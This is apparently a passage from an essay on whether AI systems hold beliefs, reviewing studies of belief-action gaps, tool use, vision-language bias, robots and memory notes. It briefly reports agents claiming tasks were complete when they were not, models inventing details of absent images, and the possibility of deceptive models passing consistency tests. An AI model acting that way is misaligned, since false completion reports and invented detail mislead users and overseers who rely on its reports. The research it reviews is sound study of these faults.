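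A model might have treated the market's price as evidence and revised its estimate. That would justify a smaller bet, but any revised estimate between the original one and the price would still favour the same side. Alternatively, the models might have had aims other than those in their instructions. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work in which models tended to fall back on their own preferences when users specified different ones. The directions of the bets correlated at around 90 per cent when Pal and colleagues changed the instructions about risk, so something stable may have guided the bets without appearing in the confidence figures.

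In a second experiment by Pal and colleagues, models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool. Their instructions said that the tool gave reliably correct answers and that they should use it only if unsure. A consistent model should search more often as its confidence falls, which would score +1 on the researchers' scale, while no relationship would score 0. The scores were mostly positive but moderate, and two models scored about 0 on one measure of confidence. In a third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models were somewhat more likely to give up answers they were less sure of, but they also abandoned some confident answers and defended some doubtful ones.

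How well the model's confidence predicted its actions depended on how the researchers measured confidence. Repeating a question and counting how often the model gave the same answer worked best, with an average consistency of 0.61. Asking for a percentage scored only 0.36, although the two methods estimated whether the model was right about equally well. When a stated percentage matches an action poorly, the percentage may therefore be a poor report of the model's belief rather than evidence that it has none.

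Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested the reports without assuming any particular aims. They described patients to four models, including two versions of GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning. In one conversation the model estimated the probability of a disease, and in a separate conversation it diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or declined to decide. The study covered four medical tasks, each with 200 patients and five repetitions.

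If the reported probability contains everything the model has gathered about the disease, its decision should add no further information about who is ill. In symbols,

P(ill | report, decision) = P(ill | report).

Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent risk of a disease for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses it in 40 and rules it out in 60. If 20 of the 40 turn out to be ill but only 10 of the 60, the model must have based its decisions partly on information missing from its reports. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test to some degree, but the failure was small for three of the four models. For those three, adding the decision to the report reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 5 or 6 per cent on average, compared with 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model.

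Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the reports guided action. As the reported risk rises, a model's choices should shift towards those that are better if the patient is ill. The choices clearly shifted this way in nine of the 16 combinations. In another six, the results were consistent with choices that never shifted the wrong way, and in one, Llama on children with fever, the choices did shift the wrong way. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passing both tests behaves exactly like some nearly rational decision-maker who holds the reported belief, but they acknowledge that a capable deceiver could also pass.

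Both studies found that a model's statements only partly predict what it does. But the failures in Yamin and colleagues' study came from decisions that carried extra information about the truth, which would be surprising if nothing like a belief lay behind them. This agrees with Smolin and Wilder's finding that one inferred number predicts many of a capable model's answers. However, none of these experiments required a model to act on a long series of results it had gathered itself.

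### Do agents act on what their tools return?

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents questions and a search tool that sometimes broke and returned paragraphs about unrelated subjects. Each agent could take up to eight actions. After each search, the researchers asked the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. The agents called the broken tool's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7 per cent of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered one. When the software forced it to answer, it got 114 right using the information it already had.

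An agent can judge that a result is useless without believing that another search would be useless too, so the agents might have had a reason to continue. Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking the models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered at once. A small Llama model answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering. Telling models about the limit on actions mostly made the smaller ones wait until the last action to answer. Only Claude Sonnet 5, one of the most capable models tested, partly adjusted when it stopped to fit the evidence without help.

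*The belief-action gap* in a simpler setting can be even starker. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three example failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still chose to walk into it. The researchers defined the gap as

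value of the best move − value of the chosen move,

where both values are averages over the positions the model might be in, weighted by how likely its activations indicate each one to be. Reasoning before a move cut the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27. But Okcu and colleagues had to infer what the model valued from its moves, and those inferred values predicted only 45 per cent of its choices in new positions, where random guessing would score 25. Part of the gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's aims.

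Zhang and Li tested stronger models on biological data. For each of 18 multiple-choice questions, they made two altered versions of the data. One removed the evidence for the correct answer, and the other reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if it was correct on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was removed, and switched to the new option when the evidence was reversed.

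| Model | Correct with the data | Correct with no data | Followed reversed evidence | Grounded in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

In one run, an agent had to name the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels. Zhang and Li had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed it was missing and answered "PECAM1" anyway, as "the only option left". The question offered no way to decline, and when they added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose the original answer less than half as often. Reversing the evidence is a fairer test because the data then support one of the options. A biologist might also distrust data that contradict established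 findings, but in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict.

The agents could follow the evidence when they had no prior answer. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. The Claude agents then followed reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent. Their failure to revise therefore looks more like an old belief overriding new evidence than an inability to revise. Shanahan's condition requires a background ability to revise, which the agents appear to have but often fail to use.

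These results also complicate the idea that more capable models are better believers. Pal and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.51) between how well models performed a task and how consistently they acted on their confidence. In Zhang and Li's experiment, however, the least accurate model, Haiku, was the most responsive to evidence. That ranking could be due to chance because there were so few agents, and some of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer without saying that evidence was missing. A more capable model may act more consistently on its beliefs but also know more answers in advance, which gives it less reason to look at the data.

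In longer tasks, agents often fail to use the evidence they gather, at least when they run on somewhat older models. Ríos-García and colleagues studied more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open OpenAI model. In 68 per cent of the transcripts, the agent gathered some evidence and went on without using it. Only 26 per cent showed the agent revising a belief because a result had refuted it. These figures depend on the judgment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the steps in the transcripts and was also one of the three models studied. They also understate how often results mattered if agents changed course without writing that they had done so.

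Some agents also misreport what they have done. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a two-week trial in which 20 researchers worked with agents that had email and control of a computer. Several times an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the computer showed that it was not. The agent may have held a false belief, or it may have just written what usually comes at the end of a task. Its later actions can help show which, because an agent that believes it has deleted a file should plan as if the file were gone.

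*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It tested agents on tasks where a user might claim that nothing depended on an item, and a search then showed whether anything did. Twenty-seven agents reliably went ahead when the claim was true, but did so in under a third of cases when the search contradicted it. Without the claim, they went ahead in about two thirds of cases with the same search result. The claim seems to have given them something to check, much as the library agent's first explanation gave its test a purpose.

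### Does the surrounding program do the checking?

A sceptic could accept that some agents correct their mistakes but credit the software, since in the library example the scaffold ran the test and the library's program produced the three days. But the agent picked dates that would expose its mistake and gave up its plan after seeing the result. A doctor who orders a blood test does similar work, deciding what to test for and what the result means for the patient, while someone else analyses the blood.

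Other products leave less to the model. Many could run a full set of tests after every change to a program, whether or not the model had any doubts, so the model would learn of a fault without looking for it. It could still form a belief about the fault, because it would still have to work out what went wrong and what to do. Automatic tests remove only one piece of evidence for belief, which is that the system searched because it was unsure.

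*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes software that carries out a policy from software that generates one. A program hard-wired to restart any server that stops responding does check the world and correct a problem, but its designers chose the correction in advance. An agent can devise a response to a fault that nobody listed. The network inside the agent is also a fixed function, as Foster acknowledges, so the difference is that the agent can handle a wider range of situations.

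Zhang and colleagues' agents are a useful test of this distinction because the researchers also built the missing response into the scaffold. After an agent had judged five results in a row useless, the scaffold removed every option except answering. With this rule in place, Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rose from 50 to 60 per cent. The designers supplied this rule for acting on the agent's judgments. When they instead put the rule in the prompt and left the choice to the model, two of four open models followed it only partly, and the other two answered early regardless of their judgments.

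In that case the sceptic is right about the model. On Shanahan's view, the whole system may still be responding to evidence, but one rule about useless searches is far from a general ability to revise beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a more ambitious scaffold that makes an agent record a degree of belief in each hypothesis and link every change to a piece of evidence. A comparable agent that only planned its work recorded no such revisions. The record makes the system's reasoning easier to inspect, but a recorded number is a belief only if it also affects which experiment the agent runs next.

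Most scaffolds do much less. Ríos-García and colleagues compared two common designs and found that the choice between them accounted for 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in success, against 41 per cent for the models' reasoning ability. Both designs were general-purpose loops, so the comparison does not rule out an effect from a specific check. But it suggests that putting a model in a loop with tools adds little unless the model can already use the results.

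### Which requirements do tools meet?

Tools help most by letting an agent's statements guide its actions. An agent that says something about a program can then change the program accordingly, and observers can see when it does not. Tools also make an agent more likely to respond to evidence, because it can produce results that no user has supplied. Whether those results change what it says and does depends mainly on the model and on any rules that designers have added.

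Tools give a system a strong but narrow connection to the world. The library agent's result depended directly on the code it was investigating, not on a human description of it. A search for news about Ann's bridge would still return somebody's report, and inspecting the bridge itself would require a sensor. Tools also do not make a system consistent, although they make its inconsistencies easier to find, as when a model bets against its own forecast.

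Acting through tools does little to make what an agent learns persist. The corrected library program will still work next March, but unless something preserves the transcript, the agent will start its next conversation without anything it learned about the clocks.

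## Do cameras and robot bodies connect a system's words to the world?

The agent that repaired the library's program could test its guesses by running the program. It could not have found out that way whether there was a dog in the reading room, because that requires a sensor or a person's report. Cameras are the most common sensors in current systems, and many chatbots accept photographs. A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder so that it can answer questions about pictures.

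### From a photograph to vectors

Suppose a user uploads a 480-by-480-pixel photograph of a dog. Software might cut it into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 30 × 30 = 900 squares. Each square contains 256 pixels with three colour values each, so it is initially a list of 768 numbers. The encoder turns each list into a vector, and its layers revise each vector based on the others, much as a language model revises the vector for "bank" based on the surrounding words. A patch of brown fur therefore ends up with different numbers beside a muzzle than beside a sofa cushion.

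A smaller network, the projector, then converts the results into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words. In the usual design, these join the vectors for the user's question in the context window, and the language model calculates probabilities for the next token as before.

The image vectors fit the words because developers train the networks on pictures with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe one method, in which a network is trained to predict whether a picture and a caption were paired in the training data. The network learns this entirely from which pictures and captions appear together. It gives related ones similar vectors, so the vector for a photograph of a dog ends up close to the vector for the words "a dog".

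### The dog and the kennel

This reliance worries Shanahan. If a user shows a system a picture of a dog and it says the picture shows a dog, nothing guarantees that the dog prompted the reply. Pictures of dogs often contain kennels, so the system may be responding to the kennel, and it might then report a dog in a picture of an empty kennel. Shanahan concludes that the system's words are merely correlated with the picture, whereas human words are causally related to the world.

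The contrast seems too sharp. Light from the dog sets the camera's pixel values, which determine the vectors, which affect the probability of "dog", and each of these steps is causal. In a footnote, Shanahan accepts that the model's computations have causal structure but denies that this creates a causal relation between words and things. When the picture is a real photograph, however, the causal chain begins with the dog, before the model computes anything.

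A hypothetical set of 1,000 training photographs helps show what could still be missing. One network trained on it has learned to output "dog" when there is a dog, and another has learned to output "dog" when there is a kennel.

| Photograph | Number | Network that responds to dogs | Network that responds to kennels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and kennel | 480 | Right | Right |
| Dog only | 20 | Right | Wrong |
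| Kennel only | 20 | Right | Wrong |
| Neither | 480 | Right | Right |

The second network is right 96 per cent of the time, and what is in the picture also causes its words, but it responds to the kennel rather than the dog. If someone edited out the dog and left the kennel, the first network would change its answer and the second would not. So a system's words can have a cause in the world without depending on what they are supposed to describe.

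A child could also make this mistake, but would soon learn better after seeing a few empty kennels and being corrected by an adult. Shanahan thinks talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that learned in a similar way, by forming hypotheses about a picture, verifying them (perhaps by asking a person), and adjusting its model to avoid repeating its errors. Most of the systems he knew of in 2022 used frozen models, which did not learn from their mistakes.

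### Do models answer from the picture or from expectation?

Researchers can test for the kennel problem by changing one detail of a familiar picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave animals an extra leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and altered flags and chessboards, among other things. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, to count the legs, stripes or pieces. All five scored 100 per cent on the unaltered pictures, but they averaged 17 per cent on the altered ones and 2 per cent on the altered animals. About three quarters of their answers on the altered pictures matched common knowledge, such as four legs for a puma with five.

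The setting contributed to the error, as Shanahan's example would suggest. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, average accuracy rose to 38 per cent. The encoders had detected the extra legs, since a probe could read the leg count from their activations with 95 per cent accuracy. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards this is a failure of use, because the network contained the right information but did not use it to answer.

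People also find some of these pictures hard, and scored between about 45 and 96 per cent under a time limit. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, therefore designed a test that people find easy, with 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one clearly visible feature, such as whether a rabbit has two ears or four. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

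| Who answered | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People, who saw each picture for a few seconds | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, the best of the six models reported in detail | not given here | 64.6% |

When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the usual number 77 per cent of the time. If they had simply had trouble counting, their errors would have been more spread out. Some recent models can count much higher than these questions require. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), the two strongest models could count plain dots fairly reliably up to about 150, although they did much worse on photographs of crowded scenes.

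The expectation comes from recognising the animal in the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in the questions, which made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the feature to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some pictures had unrealistic counts. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points. Making open models give more weight to the relevant part of the picture added 3.3 points without supplying any new information. All these gains are small compared with the 48-point gap between models and people.

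*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) investigates where the picture loses its influence. In one example, the picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the model has to complete the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach." Without the picture, it predicts "volleyball". The researchers compared cases in which the picture corrected the predicted word with cases in which the model kept it. Even when it kept the wrong word, Google's small Gemma 3 model usually confirmed, when asked directly, that the women were playing soccer. But it rejected the false claim that they were playing volleyball only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent in cases where the picture had corrected the word.

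A model that agrees with both statements does not have a consistent view of the scene, but a tendency to answer "yes" may explain part of the pattern. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because vision-language models have this tendency. In Fang and colleagues' test, the right answer was always "yes" for questions about the true activity and always "no" for questions about the false one.

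### Answers about pictures that are not there

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models questions about images in 20 categories, from medical scans to photographs, without attaching any images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested confidently described details of the missing images in over 60 per cent of cases on average. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy when they received only the questions.

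The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. It outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average because the wording of the questions revealed so much about the answers. The model's correct answers were not knowledge about the patients, because it would have given the same answers to the same questions if the patients' lungs had looked different.

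*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* explains how ordinary training permits this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best model that uses pictures with the best model that ignores them. The difference between their average training penalties is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where Q is the question, V the picture and A the answer. Each H is the lowest average penalty that a model can reach with the information after the bar. Suppose 99 in 100 photographs of dogs show four legs and one shows three. A model that never looks can give "four" a probability of 0.99 and "three" 0.01, for an average penalty of about 0.06. A perfect observer's penalty is 0, so looking gains almost nothing. For the question whether the dog faces left or right, with both equally common, the gain would be about 0.69. Training therefore rewards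 attention to the picture mainly where the answer is hard to guess. It also rarely includes a missing or mismatched picture, so nothing teaches the model what to do with one.

Ahmed and colleagues paired each training question with its proper picture, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind and an unrelated one, and trained models to decline to answer when given any of the last three. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate at which models answered about a blank or wrong picture as if it were the right one fell from 45 to 88 per cent to 3 to 18 per cent. But the trained models sometimes declined to answer when given the proper picture, which happened 3.5 to 25 per cent of the time in four runs with one model.

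So Shanahan's worry describes a real and common fault, but training can reduce it. How far the improvement extends depends on what the training covers. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that training on simple drawings of animals with varying numbers of legs raised two small models' scores on Vo and colleagues' altered animals from 0 to between 22 and 35 per cent. The benefit for other objects was smaller and less consistent, so the models had apparently learned to check legs more carefully without learning to rely on the image in general.

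### A kitchen robot in 2022

A robot has to deal with the scene around it, so it cannot get far on expectation alone. When Shanahan discussed robots, his example was SayCan, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built at Google. It had an arm, a wheeled base and a list of skills such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". At each step, a text-only language model scored how useful each skill would be for the user's request. A separate network used the camera image to estimate how likely the skill was to succeed at that moment. The robot then chose the skill with the highest product:

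usefulness given the request × chance of success in the current scene.

Suppose a user has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. With invented scores, the choice between two skills would be:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The project website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows a case in which the language model ranks picking up the sponge highest, but the robot goes to look for one. Once the sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up rises and the choice changes.

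In a practice kitchen, SayCan chose a correct series of skills for 84 per cent of 101 requests and carried out 74 per cent successfully. Without the estimates of success, it planned correctly for 67 per cent. The difference was greatest for requests that depended on what the robot had already done or was holding. It planned correctly for 64 per cent of these with the estimates and 18 per cent without them.

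The language model in this system never received the picture. If anything knew that the sponge was out of reach, it was the whole robot, which fits Shanahan's view that beliefs belong to systems. But the robot had little ability to learn that it had been wrong. After each skill, the software simply added the skill's name to the language model's prompt. If the robot dropped the sponge, the prompt would still list "pick up the sponge" as the last step. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system might not receive the feedback it needed when a skill failed.

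### What robots do now

Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In November 2026, researchers at Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime and Ropedia released one called NEO-VLA, which has no separate image encoder. 凤凰网's *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that an encoder can discard the edges, shapes and distances a robot needs for fine movements. NEO-VLA therefore passes small patches of the image almost directly to the main network. With 50 demonstrations per task, a real robot learned to place a tennis ball on top of a can and to stand a can upright inside a roll of tape.

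In one of the project's experiments, the researchers trained the network only on robot movements. It lost its ability to understand and produce text, and it succeeded in 10.7 per cent of trials in unfamiliar simulated scenes. When they added ordinary questions about pictures and text to the training, it kept that ability and succeeded in 69.4 per cent. Practice with a body did not attach the network's words to the objects it handled.

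Robots can now also respond to failure in ways that SayCan could not, although much of the correction comes from something other than the network that moves the arm:

| System | What happens when an attempt goes wrong |
|---|---|
| CycleVLA | A vision-language model predicts the failure, and the robot goes back to an earlier part of the task and tries again |
| The test in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* | A second model watches a video of the failed attempt and writes an instruction for the robot |
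| Meituan-Robotics-0 | A person takes over, and developers train the robot on both its own abandoned movements and the person's corrections |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B | The model changes its strategy after seeing the result, either calling a separate movement model or writing code for the arm |

The robot in *CycleVLA* (2026) comes closest to correcting itself, because the system predicts the failure without a person's help. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026), the second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only has to explain the failure, not notice it, because its instructions state that the robot failed and include an exact timeline from the simulator. Meituan's robot, described in Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), relies on a person to notice the failure.

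SenseTime released the last system in the table in November 2026. It averaged 34.7 in a simulated test of robot skills, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to DoNews' *商汤发布机器人视觉语言模型SenseNova-RoboRSI-27B正式版* (2026). Such scores measure how often robots complete tasks, without separating success at the first attempt from recovery after a mistake. Recovery should become easier as robots use more of their recent history. Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) reports that a new NVIDIA model can use about a thousand times as much recent visual and movement history as earlier leading models.

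Correcting a movement is different from correcting a belief. A robot arm that adjusts its path because a can has moved needs only a fast link between camera and motors. Its success does not show whether the system would withdraw the statement "the ball is on the can" after the ball rolls off. Belcamino, Kilina and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Reasoning with Inner Speech and Persistent Memory for Evidence-Grounded Human–Robot Interaction*, propose a robot assistant that may tell people only what its retrieved evidence and recent context support, and that asks for missing information before it acts. They have tested the parts of this design separately, in conversations about diet.

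### Is a camera only more input?

A sceptic could accept all these improvements and still object that they leave the language model in the same position. The model receives retrieved documents, test results and photographs alike as numbers, from which it calculates more numbers. If processing text is not enough for belief, the sceptic argues, it is hard to see why processing more kinds of input should be.

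The philosopher John Searle gave this objection its best-known form in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and an English rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes out the characters the rules give in reply, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. But he knows no Chinese and would never learn any this way. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand a language just by running a program, since the computer has nothing he didn't have in the room.

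Defenders of the systems reply say that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, but still not understand Chinese. Shanahan's distinction between the bare model and the system has a similar structure to the systems reply, although he is far more cautious about what the whole can do.

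This answer assumes that the man must have access to whatever goes on inside him. If somebody tells him in English that his house is on fire, he will run home, but his Chinese answers will not mention a fire, because the rules contain no information about it. His actions as an English speaker and his Chinese answers draw on separate stores of information, and an observer would make different predictions from each. An interpretationist therefore has some reason to ascribe two sets of beliefs, even though there is only one body. Searle would reply that none of this amounts to understanding. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, he never explained what understanding is, so the example is less decisive about belief, which many philosophers define without reference to understanding.

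According to the robot reply, the room lacks a connection to the world. If the computer were inside a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols for "dog" could be tied to real dogs. Searle took this as a concession of his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough. He also argued that the connection would not help, because the man from the room, if placed inside the robot, would still be following rules about shapes. He would not know that some of the characters he received came from the camera, or that some of those he sent out drove the motors and made the robot do things like pat a dog.

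That is true of the man, but it would also be true of a nerve cell in someone's hand or brain. The robot reply is weak if the understanding is supposed to be in the part that follows the rules, so it needs to be combined with the systems reply. Searle considered this combination too. He agreed that people who knew nothing more about such a robot would find it irresistible to credit it with thoughts, but held that they would stop once they learned that a formal program controlled it. Shanahan applies the same test to the word "belief", but not everyone will share Searle's answer.

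Cappelen and Dever's reply about text also applies to cameras, because human senses deliver only signals too. If information that arrives as a signal could not be about its source, people would have no beliefs about dogs. The sceptic may distinguish brains from computers on other grounds, such as consciousness or biology, but the objection that cameras only provide more input does not distinguish them.

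### Does it help to act on the source?

People can usually act to learn more about the source of a signal. Someone who sees a kennel and wonders whether there is a dog inside can walk round to the entrance, call or rattle a lead, and what they see or hear next will depend on whether the dog is there. A chatbot given one photograph of the back of the kennel cannot get more evidence from the scene, however long it reasons. A robot could go and look, as Shanahan asks of a system that has to report on a pot.

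Still, acting on the source cannot be necessary for belief. A paralysed woman who watches a garden through a window can believe that the dog is in its kennel, and can change her mind when it runs across the lawn. Astronomers have beliefs about stars they will never affect. In these cases, observers keep receiving evidence and revise their beliefs when it contradicts them. A fixed camera that kept sending images to a model could provide the same opportunity for revision, even if the model had no limbs.

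A system may also fail to look again when it can. Vo and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini tools for cropping and enlarging the altered pictures. It used them on only 30 per cent of questions, and its accuracy rose only from 23 to 25 per cent. It did better when it spent longer using the tools, but it was usually too confident in the expected answer to use them.

Perception alone can give a system information that its training text lacks. A photograph can show that a particular dog has an extra leg, for example, even if nobody has ever put that fact into words. Perception adds little on other subjects, since a camera in Rwanda would not show which country lies to the south unless it pointed at a map or a road sign. Coelho Mollo and Millière think feedback training can ground a model's words where images may not, and they conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for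 words to refer to things.

Being open to correction seems to matter more than having a body. After Ahmed and colleagues trained bodiless models with blank and mismatched pictures, the models' answers depended much more on whether the right picture was there. SayCan, which had a robot body, could still carry on as if a failed step had worked. A body matters for belief mainly because it gives a system more ways to discover a mistake, but this benefit is lost if the discovery changes only the system's next movement and not what it says.

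Perception, action and correction together do not guarantee belief. A thermostat has all three, but like the program that restarts a server, it only carries out a response that its designers chose. Suppose instead that a household robot finds the kennel empty, tells Ann that the dog has gone, leaves the food in the cupboard and goes to check whether the garden gate is open. An observer could predict all of this by assuming only that the robot no longer believes the dog is in the kennel.

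## Does memory across conversations give beliefs a lasting owner?

The robot that finds the kennel empty may look for the dog there again tomorrow, because the discovery did not change its weights. Many products therefore save notes between conversations. Unlike weights or activations, notes can both last for months and change when the facts do.

### How notes are saved, found and replaced

Suppose Ann tells her assistant in March that her office is in Mill Lane. Most of what she says will be of no use later, so a program typically passes the conversation to a language model and instructs it to pick out what is worth keeping. This may not be the model Ann was talking to, and she may never see what it writes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several designs. A personal agent called OpenJarvis extracts facts after every turn.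 Another, Hermes, reviews whole conversations in the background. It keeps separate files on the user, other matters and ways of doing tasks, along with a searchable archive of old conversations.

In May, Ann asks for a route to work. OpenJarvis automatically adds its notes to the context window, up to a default limit of 2,048 tokens. Other systems search their notes and may supply only the five most relevant. If the context window includes the note about Mill Lane, the model can plan the route as if Ann had just given the address.

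The office moves to Station Road in September, and Ann tells the assistant. A memory system called Mem0 compares each new fact with similar stored ones, then adds, changes or deletes an entry. If the comparison misses the old note, both addresses remain, and a later search may return the wrong one. A summary written in the summer, such as "Ann cycles along the river to Mill Lane", can also preserve the old address after the original note is deleted.

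Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents* that an old summary can override fresh evidence because a search ranks it higher, and that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. In the 435 works they surveyed, researchers paid more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting or removing it.

### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that a note can hold a belief comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which compares two imagined people. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too.

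Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because his notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her. On their view, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and it can play that role outside the head.

Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto inside his skin but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street, so they say he has a different belief. Ann's and Ben's assistants are a real case of this kind. They run on the same weights but have different notes, so they give different directions when asked the way to work. If these assistants have beliefs about where their users work, those beliefs cannot be in the weights alone.

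Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto a clear case. They consider the fourth, that he consciously endorsed the information in the past, debatable because people might acquire beliefs they never consciously endorsed, for instance through subliminal perception. The table applies all four features to chatbots, using figures from Chen and colleagues.

| Feature | Otto | A chatbot's memory store |
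|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He rarely acts without checking the notebook when it is relevant | Present if notes enter every conversation, but less clear if the agent has to search. Hermes searched old conversations in 20% of tests with one model and 6% with another |
| Easy access | The notebook is nearly always within reach | Varies. A system called A-Mem stored evidence of whether users had agreed to a proposal in 94% of cases but retrieved it in none |
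| Automatic trust | He accepts what he reads there | Often present, even when the note is wrong |
| Earlier endorsement | He wrote the entry because he accepted it | Doubtful, because another model may have written the note |

A-Mem failed because it searches by topic, and a reply such as "Perfect, make that the default" doesn't mention one. Endorsement was doubtful in the same experiments because the GPT, Qwen and Gemini models relied on notes written by a DeepSeek model, as if a nurse had filled in Otto's notebook while he was asleep. This doubt matters less if the believer is the whole system, including the model that writes the notes, but we would still need a reason to treat all its parts as one believer.

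### A belief or only the cause of one?

Critics such as the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that something can affect a person's thinking without being part of it. Otto's glasses help him form beliefs about what is in front of him, but don't contain those beliefs. On this view, Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook. Reading the entry then causes a belief about the museum, and that belief is in his head. Similarly, the note about Mill Lane would only be a cause of whatever the assistant believes once the note is in its context window.

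Clark and Chalmers reply that this explanation takes "one step too many". We don't explain Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory contained the address. Otto relies on his notebook just as constantly, so mentioning it in every explanation of his actions would lengthen the explanations without improving them. As in the systems reply to Searle, the claim is about Otto and the notebook together, not the notebook alone.

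This reply works less well for many chatbots, because the extra step often explains what they do. Chen and colleagues traced agents' errors to the point where information about users' agreement was lost. Retrieval accounted for 55 per cent of the errors with A-Mem and 35 per cent with Mem0. To predict whether an assistant will send Ann to Mill Lane, an observer may therefore need to know whether the search will find the note. Clark and Chalmers themselves accept that there might be a problem if Otto's notebook were often unavailable when he needed it. The case for saying that a store holds beliefs is stronger if the software always loads it than if the software has to search it.

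Otto also differs from a chatbot in a way that no improvement in search would remove. He had beliefs and desires before he owned a notebook, and the argument extends a mind that everyone agrees he has. Attaching a notebook to a thermostat wouldn't show that the thermostat believes what is written there. So Otto's case suggests where a chatbot might keep its beliefs, if it has any, but gives little reason to think it does.

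### A simulated town

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) try to supply that reason. They consider language agents, in which a program supplies a model with written records of observations, goals and plans. Their main example is the "generative agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville.

Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. As it moves around the town, the program adds its observations to a "memory stream" of ordinary sentences. The stream soon grows long, so a model (GPT-3.5) scores the entries for importance and selects those relevant to the agent's situation. The model also draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day, which it can revise as events unfold. Both go into the stream. One agent, which began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party,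 invited the town's residents, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its planning.

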